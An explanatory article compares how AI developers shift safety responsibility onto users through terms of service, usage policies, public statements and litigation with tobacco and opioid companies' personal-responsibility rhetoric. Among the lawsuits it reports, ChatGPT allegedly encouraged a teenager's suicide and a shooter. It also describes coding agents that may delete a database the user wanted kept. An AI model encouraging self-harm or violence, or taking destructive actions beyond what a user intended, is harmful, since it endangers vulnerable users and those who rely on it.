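# How AI developers assign responsibility for safety to users, compared with tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies

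## What it means to shift responsibility for safety to users

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot, ChatGPT, had encouraged and helped him. OpenAI responded in November that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers listed his own misuse of the product among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The case raises the question of how to divide responsibility between the user and the company when someone comes to harm through an AI system.

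AI companies say who is responsible for safety in the contracts that users accept, in on-screen warnings, in public statements, in court and in lobbying. Critics see in these statements an old argument of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, that harm follows from the customer's choice and the seller therefore owes little. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers had told a California judge to expect 50 or more. Eight state attorneys general brought their own suits that October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, liken to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

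### What developers, deployers and users can see and change

A developer trains an AI model and decides how it behaves. A deployer builds that model into its own product or service, as a shop does when it runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's model. The user gives the system instructions and receives its output. ChatGPT has no separate deployer because OpenAI both trains the model and runs the service.

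The developer, the deployer and the user control very different things. The developer trains the model, which sets its general habits, including what it refuses to do. Developers and deployers each write system instructions for their own products. These are standing directions that the model receives before the user's first message, and users seldom see them. Filters are separate programs that score messages for danger and can block them. Logs are stored conversations, which the company running the service can search for patterns across many users. Users control their prompts, some settings, and what they do with the answers. They also know things that no company can reliably find out, such as their real purpose, their age and their state of mind. If someone asks for help with a murder scene, for example, the company cannot easily tell from the request whether they are writing a novel.

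The Raine family's case against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's control over ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse requests about self-harm with one to stay in the conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in Raine's chats for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation, even though ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats. Raine could not see the moderation software's scores or change ChatGPT's instructions. He did have some control over its memory feature, which OpenAI had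 switched on by default, and the complaint notes that he left it on.

Developers have less control over open-weight models than over hosted chatbots. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's servers, so the developer has no logs to search and cannot withdraw a copy. A person with modest skill can also remove the safeguards. Much of what a developer could do to keep a hosted chatbot safe therefore falls to whoever runs the copy.

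### Causing a harm, being to blame for it, and having the duty to prevent it

People arguing about AI often switch between different meanings of "responsible". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* uses to introduce his scheme. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning he had a duty to protect them. He insisted that the storms were responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning they caused it. He was also morally responsible for the deaths, meaning he was to blame for them.

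*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's distinctions to AI and sets conditions for each. In this account, a party has causal responsibility if it was one cause of the harm, even if it was not the only or main one, so a user's prompt and a developer's training decision can both be causes of the same injury. To be blamed, a party must also have been able to act otherwise (the control condition), have been in a position to foresee the consequences (the knowledge condition), and have fallen short of the care that people owe one another. A duty comes with a role and applies before anything has gone wrong. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the means at hand and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. They consider it unrealistic, for instance, to expect a driver to take over instantly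 from a self-driving car.

*Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014) lists another of Hart's senses, capacity-responsibility, which is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct. Porter and colleagues assume that the people in their framework have this ability. That is a reasonable simplification for ship operators and engineers, but a poor one for children or people in a mental health crisis, who figure in many of the lawsuits against chatbot companies.

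A user can be to blame for harm while the developer still has a duty to help prevent it. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a woman told a California court her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her, and the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked. If her account is true, the man is to blame for the harassment, but only OpenAI could lock his account. The order was temporary and did not settle the question of damages, but it required OpenAI to help prevent harm without reducing the man's blame.

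A company that wants to deny a duty has to argue about the duty itself, as OpenAI did when a woman sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. She alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether or not OpenAI is right, its reply is about what it knew and owed, which the gunman's guilt does not settle.

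Blame often falls on the last person in the chain of events. Porter and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who absorbs legal liability that others should share. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty, but prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, despite well-documented engineering failures. The parallel with chatbot users is loose, because the driver's job was to watch the road and an ordinary user has taken on no such job. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that because a company neglected a duty, it caused the particular harm someone suffered.

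OpenAI's answer to the Raine family draws on all three meanings. It says that ChatGPT did not cause the death, which is a claim about causes. It says that Raine got around the product's safety measures, which is a claim about his conduct, and so about blame. It also says that he needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, which is a claim about who had the duty to keep him away from it. Proving one of these claims would not prove the other two.

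### The legal terms

Courts use narrower terms for the same questions. Negligence is carelessness for which the law holds someone liable. According to Porter and colleagues, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent.

American law also has strict product liability, under which an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every copy has it. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives two tests for a design defect: whether the product met consumers' expectations, and whether its design struck a good balance between risks and benefits. Failure to warn is a separate claim that the maker did not tell people about a danger it knew or should have known about. A warning does not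 always fulfill the maker's duty. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, a model jury instruction, cites a 2012 decision in a case against the gun maker Glock. On that court's reasoning, a seller might do everything reasonable to warn people and still be negligent if the foreseeable harm from the design outweighed its usefulness.

Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against a product's instructions but that its maker could reasonably have expected. Kitchen chairs are for sitting on, but chair makers know that people stand on them to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may well be defective. In California, misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if the defendant proves that the misuse was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*.

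Short of that, misuse can still reduce what the defendant pays. Comparative fault divides responsibility, and therefore damages, between the parties at fault. Under the council's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability*, a jury may count misuse that was a substantial factor in the injury. If jurors put the loss at $1 million and the injured person's share of the fault at 30 per cent, the company owes $700,000. The law can therefore treat both the user and the company as at fault, an option people often leave out when they argue publicly about AI.

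### Changing people or changing products

Individual-level measures to prevent harm rely on people to behave differently, for example by drinking less, setting a betting limit or checking what a chatbot tells them. System-level measures, such as taxes, advertising bans and age checks, change the product, the market or the rules. The two can work together, though the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that attention to individual-level measures weakens support for system-level ones.

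Public health researchers use the term commercial determinants of health for the ways in which companies' conduct affects people's health. In *Corporate practices and health*, Madureira Lima and Galea (2018) cite an estimate that about a third of deaths worldwide are attributable to behavioural risks such as smoking, drinking and poor diet. Because companies make and promote most of the products involved, they treat the companies as a cause of disease in their own right. The corporate practices they list include lobbying, casting doubt on science, and shaping public ideas about what individuals and governments are each responsible for. For example, when the American supplements industry fought stricter regulation, its publicists questioned whether the regulator should be telling citizens how to choose their diet, which presented a rule for sellers as an intrusion on buyers. The framework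 does not treat every company as a cause of disease, and Madureira Lima and Galea note that companies also produce lifesaving medicines. Whether it applies to AI developers depends on their practices.

### The charge of deflection, and a test for it

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, say that AI companies already follow the pattern of shifting responsibility to users. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "to trust them to be responsible with the tool". They also point to the line under ChatGPT's answers that tells people to check important information. In their view, it leaves users to verify the answers while the product still sounds confident. Their last example is companion apps, whose makers remind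 users that the character is not a real person. They ask why teenagers can use such an app freely if it misleads people enough to need that reminder.

Their deeper worry is that appeals to users weaken regulation, even when each appeal is sensible in itself. Drawing on research on climate debates, they argue that stories about personal virtue compete with stories about structural causes for limited attention, and that the personal stories tend to get more of it.

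The essay's claims go further than its evidence. Several of its examples are not actions by AI companies: fans berated Taylor Swift over her alleged use of AI, journalists wrote about ChatGPT mainly as a cheating problem, and colleagues shame one another for using it. The crowding-out claim comes from climate policy, and the essay offers no comparable study of AI. Maitra and colleagues do not mean "to imply that users bear no responsibility at all", and they accept that courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases an AI had made up. They object to using such incidents as a reason to relax safety measures.

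That concession leaves a line to draw. Deflection means assigning responsibility to users in place of a safeguard or duty that the company could better carry, and four questions help to tell it from a fair appeal:

1. Could the user have prevented the harm?
2. Did the user know enough to do so?
3. Could the company have prevented it more easily?
4. Did the company offer the appeal to users in place of a safeguard or a rule?

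The first two questions come from the conditions for blame, which are control and knowledge. The question about ease is a rough form of an idea from the economics of law, that a duty should go to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Only the last question concerns the appeal to users' responsibility itself. Unless the answer to it is yes, the duty may be badly placed, but the company is not deflecting responsibility. For example, a company that puts a warning beside a working safeguard is only warning users.

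A developer can hold the lawyer responsible for citing invented cases without deflecting its own responsibility. Looking up a citation takes minutes, checking sources is part of a lawyer's job, and no developer has found a way to stop its models from ever making things up. A 14-year-old attached to a companion app can, in principle, close it, but may not understand how it is affecting him or her, and the company is far better placed to find out that it is serving children. Maitra and colleagues reported in November 2025 that Replika, one such app, had no effective age verification and warned users that its AI was not equipped to give advice. On those facts, the charge that the company shifted responsibility to users looks sound, though age checks have drawbacks too, since they can require adults to hand over identity documents.

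The fourth question is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer, because it depends on what a company considered and declined to do. Altman's remark to the Senate is not enough to answer it, since a developer can sincerely believe that adults should decide for themselves and still use that belief to avoid building something.

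## Terms of service and acceptable use policies

Most people who use ChatGPT, or Anthropic's chatbot Claude, have agreed to terms of service, the contract a user must accept before using a product. In it, they make promises about how they will use the chatbot, accept a limit on what the developer would pay if they were harmed, and agree that the developer can close their account. The contract usually includes an acceptable use policy, a binding list of uses the developer forbids. Online betting sites also have account holders and terms, but people who buy cigarettes agree to no such contract. A cigarette maker could therefore only argue about the customer's responsibility after the harm, while an AI developer can write down its position beforehand and have the customer agree to it.

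### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to consumers outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. They define "Content" as both the user's input and the model's output, and state that "You are responsible for Content". The user is therefore responsible for text that OpenAI's model wrote. The terms also give the user ownership of that text, which makes this responsibility look natural, but owning the text does not help anyone tell whether it is true.

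Users also agree to check the chatbot's answers. Under OpenAI's terms, they "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it, and must not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. In the American version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic warns that answers may be wrong "even if they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity", and tells users not to rely on any answer without confirming it independently. Following that instruction would mean finding a second source for every answer, which is often the work users wanted the chatbot to save them.

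Both companies supply the service "as is", meaning that the customer accepts the product with any faults it has and the seller doesn't promise that it is accurate or fit for any purpose. Such clauses can differ widely from the way companies present their products. Microsoft's (2025) Copilot terms, which took effect that October, open by welcoming users to "your personal AI companion". Yet Microsoft had also told users in its terms that Copilot was for entertainment purposes only, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. A spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's time as a search tool and promised to change it.

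A liability cap sets the most that a company will pay, whatever the loss. OpenAI's cap is $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's American cap is the same except that it counts only six months of fees. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone with a free account could recover at most $100 from either. Anthropic applies its cap to negligence claims, and separately excludes most kinds of damages "even if the damages are foreseeable". Whether a company could foresee a harm is one of the main things courts consider when deciding if the company should have prevented it. Both companies add that the limits apply only as far as the law allows.

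An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from legal claims. OpenAI asks for one only from businesses and other organisations, but Anthropic, in its American terms, also asks consumers for one. Anthropic's consumer indemnity covers claims arising from ordinary use as well as from breaking the rules. If a woman asks Claude to write a post about a local dispute, and the post contains a falsehood about a neighbour who then sues Anthropic, she has to pay Anthropic's lawyers under the wording of the contract.

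OpenAI can suspend or close an account if the user breaks the terms, the law requires it, or the user's activity could harm anyone. Users can appeal to the company. They agree to take any further dispute, except small claims, to a private arbitrator unless they opt out within 30 days of opening the account. They also give up jury trials and class actions.

Developers can fairly reply that software companies have used clauses like these for decades. Microsoft's general services agreement has a very similar one, which says that users' content "remains yours and you are responsible for it" (Microsoft, 2025). Developers also have a business reason, because a chatbot will answer almost any question for almost anyone, often for free, and its maker cannot easily price the risk of every answer. Anthropic tells users in its contract that it would not offer the service on these terms without the limits.

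That reply is more convincing for the caps than for the clause about output. People who store a letter in an online folder wrote it themselves, so it makes sense that they answer for it, but a chatbot's reply comes from a model the company trained. Edwards and colleagues, who read the terms and policies of 13 generative AI providers, found that the providers unconditionally assigned users the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content. In their view, providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as websites do when they host other people's posts.

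### Duties over a model that users cannot inspect

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of the clauses. The researchers read the terms of six services from the position of a consumer in the European Union: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, the Chinese service DeepSeek, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. They archived 21 documents in November 2025 and answered 59 questions about each service's terms. Two people read each set independently. Their answers differed in 86 places, mostly because one reader had recorded something that the other had not, and a colleague experienced with legal terms reread the text with each pair to settle the answer.

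The six services had the same terms on the main points. Every provider made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, and liable for both, especially when a third party complains. None accepted liability for outputs, promised accuracy or described in any detail what the service does, and all six reserved the right to change the service without notice. All could suspend or end the service for violations, but none specified the penalty for each violation. None explained in the contract how users might control what the model produces.

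Pandit and colleagues argue that users cannot meet such duties. An output depends partly on the user's prompt, but the company alone chooses the training data, system instructions and filters. Five of the six providers explicitly forbid users to reverse-engineer the model or get around its restrictions, so a user who tried to find out why it produced something unlawful would risk breaking the contract. The user can only reword the prompt, without knowing whether that will help. Users also cannot see which inputs will trigger the filters, and may lose their accounts if they do. Porter and colleagues require that a duty be achievable with the means at hand, which would rule out many of these.

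The argument is strong against holding users responsible for what the model produces, but weaker against holding them responsible for what they then do with it. Users can decide not to publish a cruel paragraph about a neighbour, or look up a court case before citing it, without inspecting the model. "You are responsible for Content" covers both kinds of responsibility. Developers could separate them by holding users responsible for their prompts and for how they use the answers, while accepting some responsibility for answers that no reasonable prompt would have invited. None of the six did so. A company can also make the broad claim outside the contract, as X did when it said that users alone were responsible for sexual images of children made with its chatbot, Grok.

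Pandit and colleagues also found that users were responsible for outputs but not free to use them as they wished. Every provider except DeepSeek barred users from training models on outputs, even as a hobby, while all except Google stated in their terms that they would train on users' conversations unless the user opted out. Mistral's terms also forbade customers to report a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it, but did not make clear whether this applied to ordinary consumers.

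The study covers only documents that formed part of the contract, not help pages, technical reports or messages inside the products. Its finding that users get no guidance therefore means only that the contracts contain none. The finding that no provider accepts liability concerns outputs in particular. Some European contracts contain promises about the service as a whole, which could matter a great deal to someone who gets hurt.

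### A wrong medicine dose

Suppose a man with back pain asks a chatbot how many painkillers he can safely take in a day. The chatbot gives a number that is twice the safe dose. He takes that many and damages his liver.

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT users in the United States almost entirely favor the company. Users agree to check the output, not to use it in place of professional advice, and to rely on it at their "sole risk". A user who acts on a medical answer about themselves may also break the contract, because OpenAI forbids using output about a person to make medical decisions about that person. On paper, OpenAI owes a user at most $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, which is small enough to pursue in small claims court instead of arbitration.

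A court or arbitrator might not enforce all of this, because some states do not allow companies to disclaim certain promises or limit certain damages. Companies can still cite the terms in a dispute, as OpenAI has against the Raine family. The terms bind only the people who accepted them. If the man passed the advice on to his mother and she fell ill, the cap would not apply to her. But if the advice came from Claude and she sued Anthropic, her son would have promised, by accepting the terms, to cover the company's costs.

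The same man would be better placed in Ireland, where a dispute would involve OpenAI's conduct as well as his. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* keep the duty to check and the ban on medical decisions, but they also commit OpenAI to providing the service "with reasonable skill and care". OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that result from its breach of the terms, and for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. The $100 cap applies only to business use. The man's lawyer could argue that a wrong dose was foreseeable, citing OpenAI's warnings about errors and medical decisions as evidence. OpenAI could answer that it took reasonable care and that he ignored a plain instruction.

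Anthropic's terms for the EEA still cap its liability at €100 or six months' fees, but the cap does not apply to death or personal injury caused by its negligence. If the man could prove that such negligence caused his liver damage, the cap would not apply to his claim.

| Contract | Promise about quality | Most the company will pay a consumer | Does the consumer indemnify the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
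| OpenAI, outside Europe | None ("as is") | $100 or 12 months' fees | No |
| Anthropic, United States | None ("as is") | $100 or six months' fees | Yes |
| OpenAI, Europe | Reasonable skill and care | No fixed sum | No |
| Anthropic, EEA | "As is", apart from the consumer's legal rights | €100 or six months' fees, with no limit for injury caused by its negligence | Not in the liability clauses |

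The product is much the same in Europe and the United States, so the difference in the contracts has little to do with the technology's capabilities. OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy Updates*, which summarizes changes to its European terms, lists the promise of skill and care alongside the legal guarantee that EEA consumers have anyway. European law gives consumers rights that a contract cannot remove, and developers have written their contracts to account for those rights.

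EU law can also strike out terms that a company does include. As Pandit and colleagues explain, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive treats a term as unfair if it goes against good faith and causes a significant imbalance between the parties, to the consumer's detriment. Good faith here includes not taking advantage of a customer's inexperience or weak bargaining position. An annex lists kinds of terms that may be unfair, and three of them bear on the wrong dose:

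- A company may not be able to limit a consumer's legal rights when it performs badly. An "own risk" clause or a €100 cap could fail on this ground, although Anthropic's European terms already exempt rights that the law protects.
- A company may not be able to change the service without a valid reason. This would matter if the provider had switched to a different model shortly before the man asked, and the new one was worse at medical questions.
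- A company may not be able to reserve for itself the decision on whether the service meets the contract. Pandit and colleagues think the terms come close to this, because they give consumers no measure of quality with which to dispute a bad answer.

In the OpenAI and Anthropic contracts, the clause most open to challenge is probably the one that makes users responsible for the model's answers. A user who asks about the dose of a medicine cannot see why the model gave its answer and has little power to prevent a wrong one. The duty to check the answer is easier to defend, because the user could read the leaflet that comes with the medicine. Pandit and colleagues call most of the terms only "potentially" unfair and ask consumer authorities to investigate. However, they conclude that DeepSeek's clause applying Chinese law to everyone is unfair under the EU directive on unfair contract terms.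 Under that clause, a European who followed DeepSeek's advice on a dose would have to open proceedings in China.

Even if a court struck out every clause that hurt his case, the man would still have to show that the company had failed in some duty and that this failure caused his injury. The exception would be if he had a claim that did not rest on the contract, such as one under the EU's Product Liability Directive.

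### Coding agents and business customers

The man with back pain decided for himself to swallow the tablets, but an AI agent, which carries out a series of steps on its own, can do something harmful before the user knows about it. For example, a programmer might ask an agent to tidy up a project and return to find that it has deleted a database.

Anthropic's American terms add a third category, "actions", to inputs and outputs. Actions are things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software, and users are responsible for all of them. The company also warns that actions may not "operate as you intended". Together, the two clauses make users responsible for an action even when it is not what they intended.

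In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) found the same approach among providers of AI coding tools. The study covers 14 policy documents for nine tools, which two researchers read separately and coded for ownership, responsibility, use of data and delegation. The providers generally gave users rights in the generated code and made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, makes Copilot users fully responsible for ensuring that suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. In Treude's reading, the contracts treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, however little the user supervised it.

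Treude thinks it was reasonable to make users responsible for checking the output when the tools worked like a sophisticated autocomplete, because a programmer can read one suggested line before accepting it. This is less reasonable when agents plan and carry out long sequences of changes, because the user may see only the result, and there may be too much of it to review. Treude suggests that contracts or companies' own rules assign responsibility separately for starting a task, approving the plan, making the change and releasing it. The agent's maker could help by recording each step, since users have little chance of meeting their duty to check without that record.

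The tools differed more over who covers legal costs. Replit and Cursor required users to indemnify them, and JetBrains did so for claims about users' inputs and outputs. Treude presents Anthropic as relying on its $100 cap, although Anthropic's consumer terms also contain a broad indemnity. OpenAI, by contrast, promises to protect enterprise customers against certain claims over outputs, but withdraws that protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant citation, filtering or safety features.

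This condition contrasts with the consumer terms. OpenAI takes on a risk, gives the customer tools to reduce it, and makes its promise depend on the customer using them, so each side has a duty it can carry out. The condition also shows that a developer can accept some liability for what its model produces when the customer is valuable enough or has lawyers who ask for it.

Business customers get better terms than consumers in some respects but not others. OpenAI agrees in its *Business Terms* not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services, whereas consumers must opt out of training. But businesses remain "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", and they must indemnify OpenAI, which individual users do not have to do. OpenAI is just as strict with hospitals and clinics. Under its *Service Terms*, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information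 and use their own professional judgement about a patient. That is fair to ask of a doctor, who is trained to spot a wrong dose and already has a duty to the patient, but the man with back pain accepted much the same duty without the training.

### What acceptable use policies do

Terms of service mostly concern what happens after something goes wrong, while acceptable use policies try to prevent certain uses. The most detailed survey of these policies, Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), is now more than two years old and is most useful as history. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had the most, with 69, while the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies. Only eight restricted medical advice, and only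 four explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders. Klyman suggests that some developers were responding more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm.

Klyman describes the policies as a way to shift responsibility and liability from developers to users. He accepts that it may be workable to hold someone responsible for maliciously using a model to spread self-harm material. But a person who is thinking of self-harm and turns to the model for help also breaks the policy, and a ban on such conversations does not help them unless the developer has also built a safe response.

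Developers have two good answers to the charge that these policies deflect responsibility onto users. A policy gives a company stronger grounds for closing the account of a fraudster or a stalker, which helps protect other people. The policies also guide how developers build their models. Klyman cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, an older model, which described removing some content that violated its usage policies from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Meta trained its Llama 2 model against risks that matched its policy. For Claude 3, Anthropic used its policy to define which prompts were unsafe, and then tested whether the model was also refusing harmless ones. The charge of deflection is hard to sustain where a developer builds its rules for users into the model's refusals, but it has more force where a developer bans a use and then does little to detect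 or prevent it.

Outsiders have struggled to tell these cases apart because developers have disclosed little about enforcement. Klyman reports that in 2024, 10 of 14 developers gave some general details about enforcement to researchers compiling transparency reports. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether users received a reason for them. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

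The contracts now contain more about procedure. In its European terms, OpenAI tells users that it looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, that it will act "reasonably and objectively" before closing an account, and that they can appeal. Anthropic also has an appeals process. According to Pandit and colleagues, all six services they studied mentioned automated filtering, though none described its methods, and four offered human involvement in decisions to suspend or close accounts. Users can learn from these documents how to contest a ban, but the documents contain no figures on how many accounts a company closes, why it closes them, or how often appeals succeed. Such figures would be better evidence that a policy does more than assign blame.

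Stricter enforcement has drawbacks. To find violations, a company has to monitor conversations, including very private ones. Strict rules can also block useful work. Klyman gives the example of charities that try to make drug use less dangerous, whose questions may look like violations. He also cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted safety researchers, who could lose their accounts for testing whether a model's safeguards worked.

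Enforcement is hardest for open-weight models, since the developer has no logs to search. Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied released their main models with open weights and wrote their policies into the terms or the licence. These developers may also be unable to sue over violations, because the licences rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. Klyman still expects companies to comply, since their lawyers dislike risk. Most individuals don't want to make forbidden content anyway, but the policies are weakest against the few who do.

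Yet developers of open-weight models listed more prohibitions on average than other developers, about 25 compared with 20. This is partly because many of them reuse standard licences, but Klyman adds that developers have less to lose by banning a use when they cannot enforce the ban. Meta's Llama licences also required users to indemnify the company against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Meta may be able to do little else about a particular copy after release, but it chose, without users' involvement, what to train into the model and whether to release it.

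## Public appeals to free choice and blame for misuse

Contracts bind only the people who accept them, and few of those people read them closely. Executives also make their case in public, mostly by arguing that adults may choose for themselves how to use a product and that people who misuse it are to blame for the harm. Tobacco companies relied heavily on both arguments after first trying a different approach.

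### How tobacco companies came to blame smokers

*Cigarettes become a dangerous product* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2014) examined news coverage, legislative testimony and internal industry documents from 1952 to 1965, when evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was becoming public. It found almost no talk of smokers' personal responsibility, because the companies were still denying that smoking was harmful. More than three-quarters of the industry documents made this denial, according to *Framing health* (2013), a summary from the lead author's institute, Berkeley Media Studies Group. Spokespeople said that the causes of cancer were complex and called for more research. The few people who discussed fault blamed both smokers and the industry.

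*The origins of personal responsibility rhetoric in news coverage* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014) analysed news from 1966 to 1991 and found that tobacco industry representatives began to use responsibility arguments regularly in 1977. By the mid-1980s these arguments dominated what the industry said in public. *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook* (Mejia, 2014) links the wording to the threats companies faced. In the early 1970s they were resisting regulation, so they called smoking a personal freedom. By the 1980s smokers and their families were suing, so the companies called smoking an informed choice and said smokers were responsible for the consequences.

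The new argument conflicted with the old one, because smokers can make an informed choice only if they know the risk, and the companies had spent years telling them it was unproven. Mejia points out that the new argument also left out addiction, which makes later cigarettes a less free choice than the first. The researchers work in tobacco control, and newspapers print only some of what companies tell them, so the dates may be less exact than they look. Still, the order of events suggests that the companies chose their argument to suit the threat. AI developers have no comparable history of denial, since they have warned from the start that chatbots make mistakes.

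The tobacco industry rarely used the words "personal responsibility", preferring "freedom of choice". *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation* (Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) found that in public relations, "freedom of choice" meant the right of adults to smoke. In litigation, including lawyers' closing arguments, it meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but someone can believe that the state should let people smoke and also that cigarette companies should pay for some of their customers' cancer treatment. The paper concludes that the courtroom meaning influenced the industry's wider public message.

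Tobacco companies still appeal to consumer choice. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* (Fitzpatrick, Dance and colleagues, 2022) studied annual reports that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco published from 2011 to 2019, and press releases up to early 2021. It found that both companies shifted responsibility for continued tobacco use onto consumers. British American Tobacco promised its customers a choice of products "across the risk continuum", and Philip Morris International wanted them to make "an informed choice". The paper interprets this as covertly blaming anyone who fails to pick the less harmful product. That interpretation goes further than the quotations, and selling a less harmful product is a real change by the company. But both companies also kept selling cigarettes, and talking about the customer's choice draws attention away from that decision.

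Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, blamed its customers far more harshly. *Pills and the damage done* (McDonald, Eide et al., 2024) quotes an internal message that urged the company to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible" and called them "reckless criminals". Richard Sackler, then Purdue's president, wrote it in a 2001 email. The paper misattributes it to his uncle Arthur Sackler, who died in 1987, before OxyContin existed. People did abuse OxyContin, but Purdue had advertised the drug as less prone to abuse, and in 2003 the US Drug Enforcement Administration found that the company's marketing had "very much exacerbated" the abuse.

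In *How personal responsibility arguments help industries avoid regulation*, Mejia (2013) compared the tobacco coverage with news about food and drink companies from 2000 to 2011. Tobacco companies had explicitly blamed their customers, while food companies mostly presented themselves as "part of the solution" to diet-related disease. AI developers usually sound more like the food companies than the tobacco companies.

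### Altman on treating adults like adults

Sam Altman made his best-known appeal to users' responsibility, a remark about trusting adults with the tool, at a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025. He said adult users needed "a lot of freedom" to use AI as they wished, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation*. His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), also promised users a great deal of freedom, but with "common-sense restrictions to prevent harm". At the hearing, he said he did not think the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards for AI development, though he said this could be helpful. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Altman and the other company witnesses urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

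This resembles the tobacco industry's message of the early 1970s, which set personal freedom against regulation. An important difference is that Altman was talking about OpenAI's own restrictions on what ChatGPT would do, which some users found too strict. A company can loosen such restrictions without claiming that users should bear the losses if something goes wrong. OpenAI does make that claim in its contracts and in court, and it needs to justify it separately.

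Altman returned to this theme on 14 October 2025, while OpenAI faced scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users. He wrote on X that the company would relax ChatGPT's restrictions and, from December, allow erotica for adults who had verified their age, as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". The next day he said erotica was only one example of "more user freedom for adults", according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025). Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported.

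Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for people with mental health problems, but that this made it less useful and enjoyable for many others, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*. He said that harmful content would stay forbidden and that teenagers would keep stronger protections. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* quotes him as saying OpenAI would treat users in a mental health crisis "very differently from users who are not".

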